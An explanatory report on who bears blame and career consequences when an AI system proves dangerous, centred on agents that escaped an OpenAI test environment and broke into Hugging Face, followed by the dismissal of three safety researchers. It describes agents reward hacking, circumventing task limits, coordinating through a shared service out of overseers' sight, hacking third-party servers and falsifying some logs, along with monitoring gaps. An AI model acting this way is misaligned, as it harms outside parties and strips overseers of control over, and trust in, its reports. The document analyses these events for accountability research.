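# Accountability and career consequences for researchers when an AI system proves dangerous or out of control

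## What accountability means when an AI system escapes its makers' control

When an AI system turns out to be dangerous, other people may blame the researchers who worked on it for what it did, and an employer may punish them for talking about it. A "researcher" here is anyone who designs, trains, tests or monitors an AI system, whatever their job title. The "developer" is the company or institution that builds the system, and an "incident" is an event in which the system causes harm or acts outside the limits its developer set.

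In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own for long stretches) escaped an isolated test environment at OpenAI and broke into servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In November, California sued OpenAI over that attack and related incidents (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Between the attack and the lawsuit, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The researchers said the company had punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

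The risk of being blamed for harm and the risk of being punished for reporting it can fall on different people. In an invented case, Priya writes training tasks, and one of them has a flaw that rewards a model for getting around a barrier. Months later, a model that trained on her task and thousands of others breaks into a stranger's server during a test. Marek, who monitors tests and had no part in the training, notices and describes the event to an outside evaluator. Priya's colleagues trace the behavior to her task and stop inviting her onto projects. The developer dismisses Marek for sharing confidential logs. A law against retaliation might help Marek but would not help Priya, who needs tolerance for honest mistakes. If Priya had found the flaw herself and disclosed it, she would have faced both risks.

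### Who has a hand in a model

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, has no single maker. The work divides roughly like this:

| Job | What the person can know | What the person can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training tasks | What a task asks for and how the grader scores it, but not every shortcut a model will find | A faulty task, if someone notices the fault |
| Training the model | Scores over the run, and a sample of the model's many attempts | The training run |
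| Building the test environment | Which connections they meant to leave open, but not undiscovered flaws in the software | Access to networks and shared services |
| Running tests | What the test measures and which safeguards are off | The test |
| Monitoring | Whatever the monitoring tools flag | Often nothing directly: they pass the alert on |
| Answering alerts | The alert, plus the context they can gather in a few hours | The run, if they have the authority |
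| Approving release | Summaries that others send up | Release, and sometimes internal use |
| Supplying software or test sets from outside | Their own component | Faults in that component |

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes people in most of these positions. By its account, several people knew of some of the warning signs, but nobody in charge knew of enough of them. The test set's creators said that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. In late May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents in a shared software service. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On July 5, responders took the shared service offline after finding that agents had taken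 administrator control of it. The leaders of incident response did not yet realize that the agents were using it to coordinate, and testing resumed on July 7. The agents then got out through another, previously unknown flaw in the same software, which came from an outside supplier.

People see even less across company boundaries. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses Cobbe and colleagues' term "accountability horizon" to describe how a participant sees little of the chain beyond the partners it has contracts with. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that suppliers keep knowledge of risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and that a risk can arise from the interaction of several parties' components rather than from any one party's decision. In that case, the danger might have stayed hidden even if every contributor had shared all it knew. The difficulty of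 blaming any individual when many people each contributed a little is called the problem of many hands.

Accountability depends on authority as well as knowledge. After the break-in, OpenAI said it would "clarify decision rights", meaning who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve its return to service. Under its new monitoring rules, teams that receive a severe alert should pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Such rules protect the public and also change what the on-call researcher can reasonably be blamed for. Researchers can reasonably defend not stopping a run if they had no clear right to stop it, but their defence is much weaker if they had a written duty to do so.

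### Why a trained system can do what nobody wrote into it

A person writes the instructions in an ordinary computer program, so if the program deletes the wrong file, an investigator can usually find the line responsible and who wrote it. Researchers produce much of an agent's behaviour through reinforcement learning instead of writing it themselves. They choose the tasks and how an automatic grader scores them, let the model try many times, and adjust its internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

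In one example from OpenAI's report, an agent in training had to recreate a piece of software without access to the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and submitted the copy. The grader checked whether the answer was right and gave a reward because it was, so the training strengthened the habit of going around the barrier. OpenAI later reviewed old records and found that this kind of cheating had risen over the training runs behind the July incident. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model earns the reward without doing the task as its designers intended.

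An AI agent can, in OpenAI's words, "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The harm may trace back to thousands of rewards, nearly all of which looked sensible when someone set them, so it is harder to infer from the harm that the system's maker erred. If no person meets the usual conditions for blame, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

The makers of such a system still bear some responsibility, even if it is weakened. OpenAI describes reward hacking as a long-standing problem and was already writing about it a decade ago. No researcher could have predicted the attack on Hugging Face in detail, but plenty of them could have predicted that a capable model with an impossible task would look for a way to cheat. People also made choices that affected how likely an attack was. OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure the models' full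 abilities. It later found that the instructions and software around its public products could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, though this is the company's own measurement, made after the event. Fault therefore depends less on who wrote the behaviour than on who chose the reward, the containment and the monitoring, and what they knew at the time.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits a 1996 warning by Helen Nissenbaum, one of its co-authors, that software makers escape responsibility by treating "bugs" as unavoidable. AI developers can make a similar excuse by saying "the model learned it by itself." That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether someone should have checked the model.

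### Explaining, blaming, suing, disciplining, shunning

People use "accountability" for all of these, and they come apart in practice.

Under the political scientist Mark Bovens's standard definition of accountability in the strict sense, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a boss, a court, a parliament or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential, even if nobody ever imposes them. He does not consider openness alone enough, because a company can publish a great deal without answering to anyone. The 15 US states in the coalition announced in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* were asking for an account when they demanded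 transparency from OpenAI after the breach, and no court had to find anyone at fault first.

Cooper and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that a person deserves moral blame for a harm only if they helped cause it and did so by acting badly. A researcher can owe an explanation without deserving blame. Someone who deserves blame can also escape being held accountable, because institutions sometimes choose the accountable person based on wealth, rank or ability to explain what happened. This mismatch between accountability and fault also affects people at the bottom of the hierarchy. Writers on automation call the person nearest the system a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

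Liability is a legal duty to pay, or exposure to punishment, for harm. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California's complaint names two OpenAI entities and no individual, but adds 100 unnamed "Does", a placeholder for parties the state may identify later. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, and no court had ruled when the suit became public. OpenAI replied that the case singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A suit can also name a person. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announced a suit against both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman,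 whose job is far removed from that of the staff who respond to alerts. That case concerns ChatGPT's effects on the public, not escaped agents.

In workplace discipline, the employer applies its own rules and judges a case in which it has an interest. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI gave a "breach of trust" as its reason for the three dismissals. Such a finding does not establish moral blame or liability, and outsiders may never see the evidence for it.

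A person can lose their reputation without any formal procedure, and there is nobody to hear an appeal. Bovens cites Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner whose public image and career collapsed amid publicity about allegations of nepotism and corruption. Loss of reputation may be the most serious penalty for a scientist, whose next job depends on what colleagues think.

### What can happen to a career

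Dismissal is the most visible outcome, and reassignment is the hardest to interpret. In 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, who led its work on catastrophic risks, to a job on AI reasoning, and CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* did not attribute the move to any failure on his part. Resignation can be a protest. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very capable AI, left the same year complaining that safety had lost out to products, and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo gave up equity so that he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* (2024). Neither man left because a system he worked on had done harm, so their cases belong under the second risk, that researchers suffer for speaking out.

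Prosecution is among the most formal consequences a researcher could face. Bovens lists penal sanctions as one possible consequence, along with fines and disciplinary measures. Less formally, a researcher may lose standing but keep the job, or nothing may change.

People who cause a failure are sometimes rewarded for how they handle it. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, describes an engineer who released a change that took down a critical service and reversed it within four minutes. For the quick recovery and the candour, the engineer received two small bonuses from colleagues and applause from thousands of staff, including the founders. However, the harm was small and the engineer had tested the release thoroughly. It is unclear whether staff would have applauded after a four-day outage.

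### Just culture and blameless review

Just culture is a policy that spares honest mistakes from punishment but still punishes recklessness and deliberate harm. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who worked on safety in aviation and then in hospitals, set out its three classes of conduct in PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007). (His primer of 2001 had four, as PSNet's *Patient Safety And The "Just Culture"* (2017) records, so the scheme has moved a little.) Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021) pairs each class with a response:

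- **Human error** is a slip, like drifting over the speed limit without noticing. The institution redesigns the system so that the slip is harder to make.
- **At-risk behaviour** is a shortcut whose danger the person no longer sees or believes to be justified, like a nurse who skips the second identity check because she knows the patient. The institution coaches the person and removes whatever rewards the shortcut.
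- **Reckless behaviour** is conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Marx's example is the drunk driver. The institution considers sanctions.

In an AI lab, a slip might be a mistyped network rule. A shortcut might be a team's habit of letting tests continue through minor alerts because they usually turn out to be nothing. Recklessness might be switching off an agent's monitor to meet a deadline, despite knowing that the agent has already escaped.

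Marx insists that the institution judge the choice rather than the result. A reckless surgeon whose patient recovers should face the same action as one whose patient dies. Hospitals tend to tolerate risky conduct until someone gets hurt and then take action against the last person to touch the patient, which he calls severity bias. For AI, the principle would mean treating a reckless test the same way whether it stayed contained or reached a stranger's servers. It would also make the organisation responsible for the harm and the individual responsible only for the choice.

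The hard part is telling a bad habit from recklessness. Patient Safety Solutions suggests asking whether others in the organisation would likely have made the same choice. If so, the conduct was probably at-risk and not reckless. This test works tolerably where a profession has settled norms, but it excuses everyone in a lab where everyone ignores the alerts. Marx partly concedes this, since he thinks local culture decides what counts as reckless. He also warns that a hospital that announces a strict rule and then fails to enforce it will soon return to its old habits. Claims to have a just culture deserve some suspicion as well. ECRI's *The differences between human error, at-risk behavior, and reckless behavior* reports that organisations readily say they have one when direct observation contradicts them.

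A blameless review is a written study of a failure that looks for causes in the system and does not fault individuals. In Google's version, reviewers assume that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had, and ask why that information was incomplete or wrong. They do this because people who expect to be shamed will not bring problems to light. But a review that starts from this assumption cannot identify someone who was reckless. An institution that wants both candour and discipline needs a separate disciplinary process, and its staff need to believe that what they write in the review will not be used in that process.

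### What different kinds of evidence can show

Case reports show what happened to particular people, but usually rely on accounts from parties with a stake in how the story is told. Philosophical arguments can establish who would deserve blame on given premises, but not whom employers punish. Experiments are better at identifying causes, since the experimenter can change one detail of a story and see whether blame shifts, but the participants are judging strangers they have only read about. Career records cover many real people over years, but leave out everyone whose mistake never surfaced. A formal model shows what a researcher would do under stated assumptions, but those assumptions need to be tested separately.

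Aviation and medicine come closest to a real test of how punishment affects reporting, because institutions there have changed how they punish mistakes and counted the reports that followed. But a rise in reports can mean more honesty or more accidents, and a pilot's mistake is not much like an AI training run. Other evidence is limited too, because laws and company rules record only promises, and testimony comes only from staff willing to give it.

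Nearly all of the real-world evidence is biased because it leaves out incidents that stay hidden. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which NPR reported was more than the company had disclosed publicly or outsiders had found. The figure comes from a plaintiff's complaint and refers to the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed attacks. Still, if the figure is roughly right, anyone who had studied only the public cases saw only a fraction of the incidents. The company's own tally would also omit any that its monitors missed.

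Known cases can overstate or understate how often incidents lead to dismissal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 incidents occur, 20 become known, and someone loses a job over five of those 20. Dismissal then follows 25% of known incidents but only 5% of all incidents. Now suppose instead that researchers conceal exactly the incidents they expect to be fired for. The known cases will be the mild ones, dismissals will look rare, and the count will not reflect the fear that keeps the other incidents hidden.

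## How blame was assigned after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

Most of what outsiders know about how OpenAI's staff acted before the break-in comes from OpenAI. On August 26, 2026, the company published its technical report and a summary for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. Both documents describe the agents' actions in detail, sometimes to the minute, but they name no staff, report no disciplinary action and leave several human decisions unexplained.

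The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took complete control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says this did not affect its customers' data. Most of the agents ran on a research model that the company never meant to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

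### What staff knew between May and July

The trouble began in training on May 8, when an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't open. OpenAI says it had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a workaround, and tried but failed to reach the internet through a shared service that supplied agents with software. Four days later, in a different training run, an agent left a note in that service asking for a missing file. Other agents found it and added their own notes. By May 26 agents were using the service to reach the internet, and around then an internal team noticed the notes and some of the forbidden internet access.

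OpenAI does not say which team this was, whether it could stop a training run, or whom it told. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not know what the messages meant, but that doesn't show the team kept quiet. The team may have filed the matter as a bug, or told research managers who then did nothing. OpenAI also doesn't say what the team's members would have risked by pressing harder. They would have been casting doubt on their own work if the training run was theirs, or asking colleagues to lose time over a few odd files if it wasn't. These are guesses about ordinary incentives in a lab, and neither document contains evidence that anyone held back out of fear.

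The best chance to change the outcome was probably in May, when the model behind most of the attack was in training and agents could still pass messages and reach the internet. OpenAI thinks the training reinforced the habit of improvising ways to communicate. Stopping the training then might have produced a different model, while stopping a test in late June would have ended only that test. OpenAI does not draw this conclusion, but it follows fairly directly from the company's account of how the habit arose.

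On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test, gained administrator rights over the shared service. An alert followed the next day, and the responders who traced it to the test also found that agents were using the service as a message board and to reach other machines. So a second group of staff knew about the messages more than a week before the July outage. The on-call staff still advised letting the run continue.

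That advice can fairly be defended. ExploitGym tests whether a model can hack, so signs of hacking may have looked like the test working as intended. The responders also seem not to have known about the administrator rights, which OpenAI reports finding only on July 5. But the agents were supposed to work alone and stay inside their test environment, and the responders had evidence that the agents were doing neither.

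OpenAI doesn't say who received the advice or whether that person could have overruled it. An on-call responder who stops a run has to face the team that loses its results, and looks jumpy if the alarm proves false, while one who lets the run continue usually hears no more about it. An on-call system without a firm rule for stopping runs therefore creates pressure to let them continue, though nobody outside OpenAI knows whether this affected the staff that day.

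The restart in July is harder to defend. After the outage, the people in charge knew that agents under test had taken over a shared internal service. They had the service rebuilt, closed the routes they knew about, and warned the supplier, JFrog, on July 6. Testing resumed the next day. The takeover was alarming even without the messages, but they treated it largely as a software fault. Agents reached the internet again less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. These leaders presumably had more authority and less to fear from colleagues than the on-call staff, although a longer halt would have delayed tests the company wanted.

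No alarm stopped the tests over the next eleven days. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used this software on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat generous, because OpenAI tuned the monitor after the event to recognise this kind of behaviour. Still, the on-call staff had no alert to respond to, so the relevant choice came earlier, when somebody left the monitor off or nobody thought to switch it on.

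Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On July 19 a separate alert led responders to agents inside OpenAI's systems, and about five and a half hours later the responders began stopping the tests. On July 20 they found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI made its own public disclosure on July 21. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that the company was unaware of the breach for a week.

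Once OpenAI's staff connected its agents to the attack, they told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. That was quick, but it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat an incident that nobody else could trace. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their records, so concealment would probably have failed. An update of July 28 is better evidence of candour. In it, the company volunteered that its models had also used exposed passwords on four accounts at other services, and on a few more during other tests.

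### Who does what in OpenAI's sentences

In the first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) called its models "hyperfocused" on solving the test. The models are the subject of most sentences about the attack, and the staff appear mainly as people who detect, investigate and repair. OpenAI did not mention the warnings of May and June, which it may not yet have pieced together.

The August report is much fuller. Its sentences still distribute the action unevenly:

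| Grammatical subject | Example from the report | What a reader cannot learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents | They get around controls, share passwords and attack Hugging Face | Who set up the training that rewarded such habits |
| The software | A faulty component hands out administrator rights | Who decided that many agents should share one login |
| OpenAI | The company takes the service offline and warns the supplier | Which manager made the decision |
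| Unnamed staff | A team "observed", responders "investigated", on-call staff "advised" | Whom they told, and who had the last word |
| No person | "Cyber evaluation workloads resumed on July 7" | Who approved the restart |

Making the agents the subject is accurate when they acted without instructions. The last two rows are more troubling. A reader can identify by role only the team that saw something in May and the staff on call in June. The people who chose the shared login, left the monitor off or approved the restart are never mentioned. Someone looking for a culprit would therefore start with those who noticed the problem, which is how a moral crumple zone forms. OpenAI may not have intended this, because responders leave alerts and tickets behind, while a decision not to install a safeguard may leave no record.

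The two August documents also differ by one word. OpenAI writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the summary that they "should have". Only the second wording concedes that the company fell short of a standard. In the summary, OpenAI also admits weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings and escalated them. It published both documents on the same day, so the difference can't reflect a change of mind. It may reflect legal caution in the technical report, or two writers working from different drafts.

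Both sentences contain the phrase "the benefit of hindsight", which is too kind. By June 27, the responders had already worked out that agents were using a software service to send messages, but they did not understand where it could lead.

The summary uses the franker verb but leaves out the June 27 decision. Its timeline goes straight from the agents gaining administrator rights on June 26 to the outage on July 4. The technical report describes the decision in its main text, but the table of key events at the end omits both it and the sighting in May. The table includes the alarms of July 5 and July 19, which led to action. OpenAI labels the entries "technical events", which may explain some of the selection, though the July 19 alert was no more technical than the June 27 one.

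In its July 28 update, OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. A month later it disclosed that a model from the same family as Astra, its next product, had taken part in the July 19 break-in at OpenAI's own systems. It added that this model was separate from Astra and had different later training. Both statements can be true, but the July update was worded so narrowly that readers would not have guessed what OpenAI later disclosed.

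OpenAI calls the report technical and leaves the conduct of its staff to a separate review, which it says is still under way. That review covers how the company responds when models misbehave in training and testing, including the "process and operating practices" behind its slow reaction. The Safety and Security Committee, a board-level committee that oversees the company's safety work, has reviewed the repairs. OpenAI does not say whether the committee questioned any executive about the restart, or whether the company will publish the ongoing review.

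OpenAI's report names no one, as a blameless review might, but it gives only the on-call staff's conclusion that the run was safe. A review of the kind Google describes would also explain why they thought so and what information they had. The company says that outside lawyers helped run the response and that it hired experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist those lawyers. American companies often arrange investigations this way so that they can argue that the findings are legally privileged. Leaving out names and motives protects junior staff from public abuse and managers from questions, and the report alone doesn't reveal which of these OpenAI intended.

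### What the outside investigators could ask

OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, to investigate the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

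Forlini noted that OpenAI's report omitted the instructions its researchers had given the agents, so a reader might have wondered whether somebody had carelessly told them to succeed by any means. Wijk and colleagues reported that each agent was told to solve its task by one specified route and warned that it would fail if it used another. Agents discussed this limit at length and looked for ways around it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. The wording of the task is therefore unlikely to be at fault, although Wijk and colleagues also reported an estimate by the test's creators that 30% to 40% of its target programs may be impossible to exploit as specified.

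OpenAI had said in July that the models were seeking the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had already found a way to produce the required answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer would judge them. The agents were guarding against a check that OpenAI had never switched on. In its August summary, OpenAI agreed that the whole effort had not improved their score.

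The investigators could say little about people, however, because of the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, which excludes the May sighting and the later break-in at OpenAI. The seven agreed questions were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the nature of the test contributed. None concerned the on-call advice of June 27 or the restart of July 7, although both fall within the period. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs.

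METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which the investigators estimate was worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed direct quotes from thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, while the private version quoted more than a hundred. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

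METR needs good relations with AI companies, and a harsh report might discourage the next company from inviting investigators in. The investigators write that this pressure affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. They were a weak forum in Bovens's sense, because they could ask questions and publish a judgement within limits but could not impose consequences, and the company under examination had set the terms.

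OpenAI cooperated well beyond the original plan. It had first offered two days and about 285 selected records of individual agents' work, and it later increased the number of records to about 1,300. The investigators spoke with nine researchers in some depth, mainly about the agents and the data. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

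The two reports disagree about how far the agents falsified their records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors and graders ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the records they examined, all of them small experiments as far as they could tell. The two groups may have meant different logs. But if agents can alter part of the record, an employer should be careful about disciplining a responder for missing something that the record now appears to show.

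### Whom others blamed

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, blamed nobody in particular. He called the attack "indicative of the times we are in", according to Forlini's *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he avoided questions about the incident at a press event that week because the company was still investigating. The August report has a similar tone in places. It describes the attack as the result of a rare and unexpected combination of events and addresses its lessons to the entire industry.

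Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls it an open secret among AI developers that they had long expected an incident of this kind (Toner, 2026). If she is right, they should have known to prepare for one, even if the exact path of the attack surprised everyone. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models during testing within weeks of this one, which fits her claim. The disclosures also partly excuse OpenAI's staff, whose practices may have been normal for the field. They excuse the companies less, because the companies set those practices.

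The Stack blamed the team that saw the forbidden internet access in May and "took no decisive action". That is a reasonable summary of the published facts, but it assumes that the team could have acted decisively. OpenAI has since written rules on who may stop a run, which suggests that it was unclear at the time who had that authority.

Others objected to the story's focus on the machine. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor, rejected the idea that the agent had run "amok" when Scientific American asked him. An agent that chases a test score far past its limits is still doing what its makers trained it to do, even if they didn't want that result. Calling it a rogue suggests a betrayal and draws attention away from the training. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's July statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second."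 He thought the company was content to advertise how capable its models were.

Hutchins also pointed out that hacking law depends on whether a person broke in knowingly. OpenAI says none of its staff knew about the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it ended, so a prosecutor would struggle to find anyone who meets that test. The staff who saw internet access in May knew about a breach of OpenAI's own limits, which is different from knowing about a crime against another company.

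Some safety experts took the incident as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, ties safeguards to such levels. If the experts were right about the research model, whoever judged its abilities and approved the conditions for using it may have made the largest mistake, well before any alert reached the on-call staff. OpenAI said in August that Astra-class models might have critical cyber capabilities, but did not say this about the model that led the attack.

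Hugging Face directed its demands at OpenAI and did not single out any employee. In OpenAI's July 21 statement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked the company for its collaboration and said that no single company could solve AI safety in secret. Four days later he was asking for "radical transparency". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he had met OpenAI executives and requested $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences, along with details of the hack for others to study. Meeting these requests would repair some of the damage and inform other defenders without anyone losing a job.

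Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called for industry-wide rules requiring independent testing and disclosure of security incidents (The National, 2026). Mandatory disclosure would make reporting a duty, so it would no longer depend on whether staff like the May team felt able to raise concerns.

### What followed for staff and for the company

By July 23, OpenAI had shut down nearly all work involving the model and others in its family, and had locked the models away. On July 29 it found and stopped one copy it had overlooked. It also paused part of its training and moved staff to security, safety and alignment (making models behave as intended). Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that these transfers were a punishment. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers later in the year, but the stated reason was the handling of sensitive information.

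OpenAI also changed how it responds to alarms. Monitors now page staff at any hour for the most serious alerts, and the people paged are allowed to end the experiment. The company plans to specify which teams must join a response, and it is building a system that would stop a test automatically if nobody answers quickly. An automatic stop would make it somewhat easier to raise an alarm, since no individual would have to justify the interruption to annoyed colleagues. Somebody would still have to choose what counts as a serious alert, and a team under pressure could set the threshold too high.

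State officials can legally order OpenAI to hand over evidence, which METR and Redwood could not do. In the week of the August report, Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena as part of an investigation into the attack. Axios reports that other states' attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents. California's lawsuit in November gives that state another way to seek them. Such records could show whom the May team told, who received the on-call advice on June 27 and who approved the restart.

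## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

OpenAI's reports on the Hugging Face attack mention no dismissals over the decisions that let it happen. But on October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had parted ways with three researchers. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its inquiry. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

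The dispute is over whether the three researchers mishandled sensitive information, as OpenAI says, or whether that was a pretext for dismissing them. Nobody claims that they caused the attack or failed to stop it.

### A safety argument about a trade secret

OpenAI's recent models write out working notes, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Staff can read the notes to see what a model is trying to do, and OpenAI used them to investigate the attack. In 2025, before they joined the company, Korbak and Balesni led a paper urging developers to preserve the ability to monitor models this way. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. By the summer of 2026, people at AI companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning.

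The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies to stay away from such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel with two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, got permission to talk to Greenblatt about it, and sent him a version without company secrets.

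Meanwhile, Korbak was complaining internally that METR would not get enough access for its inquiry. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. METR had hired Greenblatt on contract to help with the inquiry, and Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal chat and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

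It is hard to warn an outsider that a design is dangerous without revealing something about it. OpenAI treats its designs as one of its most closely guarded secrets. Anthropic also protects its designs. When it gave METR's staff nearly the same access as its own employees, it told its employees not to share model architectures because the risk of leaks was too high. The researchers' safety work therefore brought them close to the information OpenAI most wanted to protect, and an honest person could have misjudged what they were allowed to share.

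All three had also publicly criticised the industry. According to KJZZ, Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up, and in July more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for it. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, collects some of the researchers' posts. Balesni put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

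### From a news article to three simultaneous meetings

On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", but he also worried about companies racing to build models that nobody can monitor. On September 9, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI how technical changes to Astra, including "opaque recurrence", would affect oversight of its agents.

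Within weeks of the article, OpenAI told staff it was looking for the source of the leak. Its security team called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, along with others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators said they suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to look at the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the researchers had set those chats to delete messages automatically.

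About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as October 1, the day the news broke. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. In its first statement, the company accused three unnamed people of mishandling sensitive information outside its procedures.

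The three then wrote a four-page letter to board members and OpenAI's safety bodies. They asked the company to bring in outside safety auditors as it had promised, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and keep letting its researchers talk openly with outside experts. A research leader told staff in a memo on October 7 that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with these requests. The researchers published the letter the next day, and OpenAI replied publicly on October 9.

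### OpenAI's case

OpenAI says in its reply, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a significant breach of trust beyond anything described in the letter. The company told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and is "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith.

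The disappearing messages are probably the best support for this account. While looking for a leak, OpenAI found that its staff had been exchanging self-deleting messages with the man it suspected on Signal, an app it had not approved for work, and it could no longer check what they had told him. That is a reason to lose trust in someone even without proof of a leak, particularly someone who will go on handling secrets. OpenAI says the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company may also have been unusually nervous about spying, since police had recently arrested a man accused of bugging its meeting rooms.

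OpenAI had long tolerated criticism from these three. It appointed Korbak to work with METR even after he complained about METR's limited access, and Balesni argued against opaque designs in front of the chief scientist. This history and the timing of the dismissals, which were sure to attract attention, are reasons to doubt that OpenAI wanted to silence critics.

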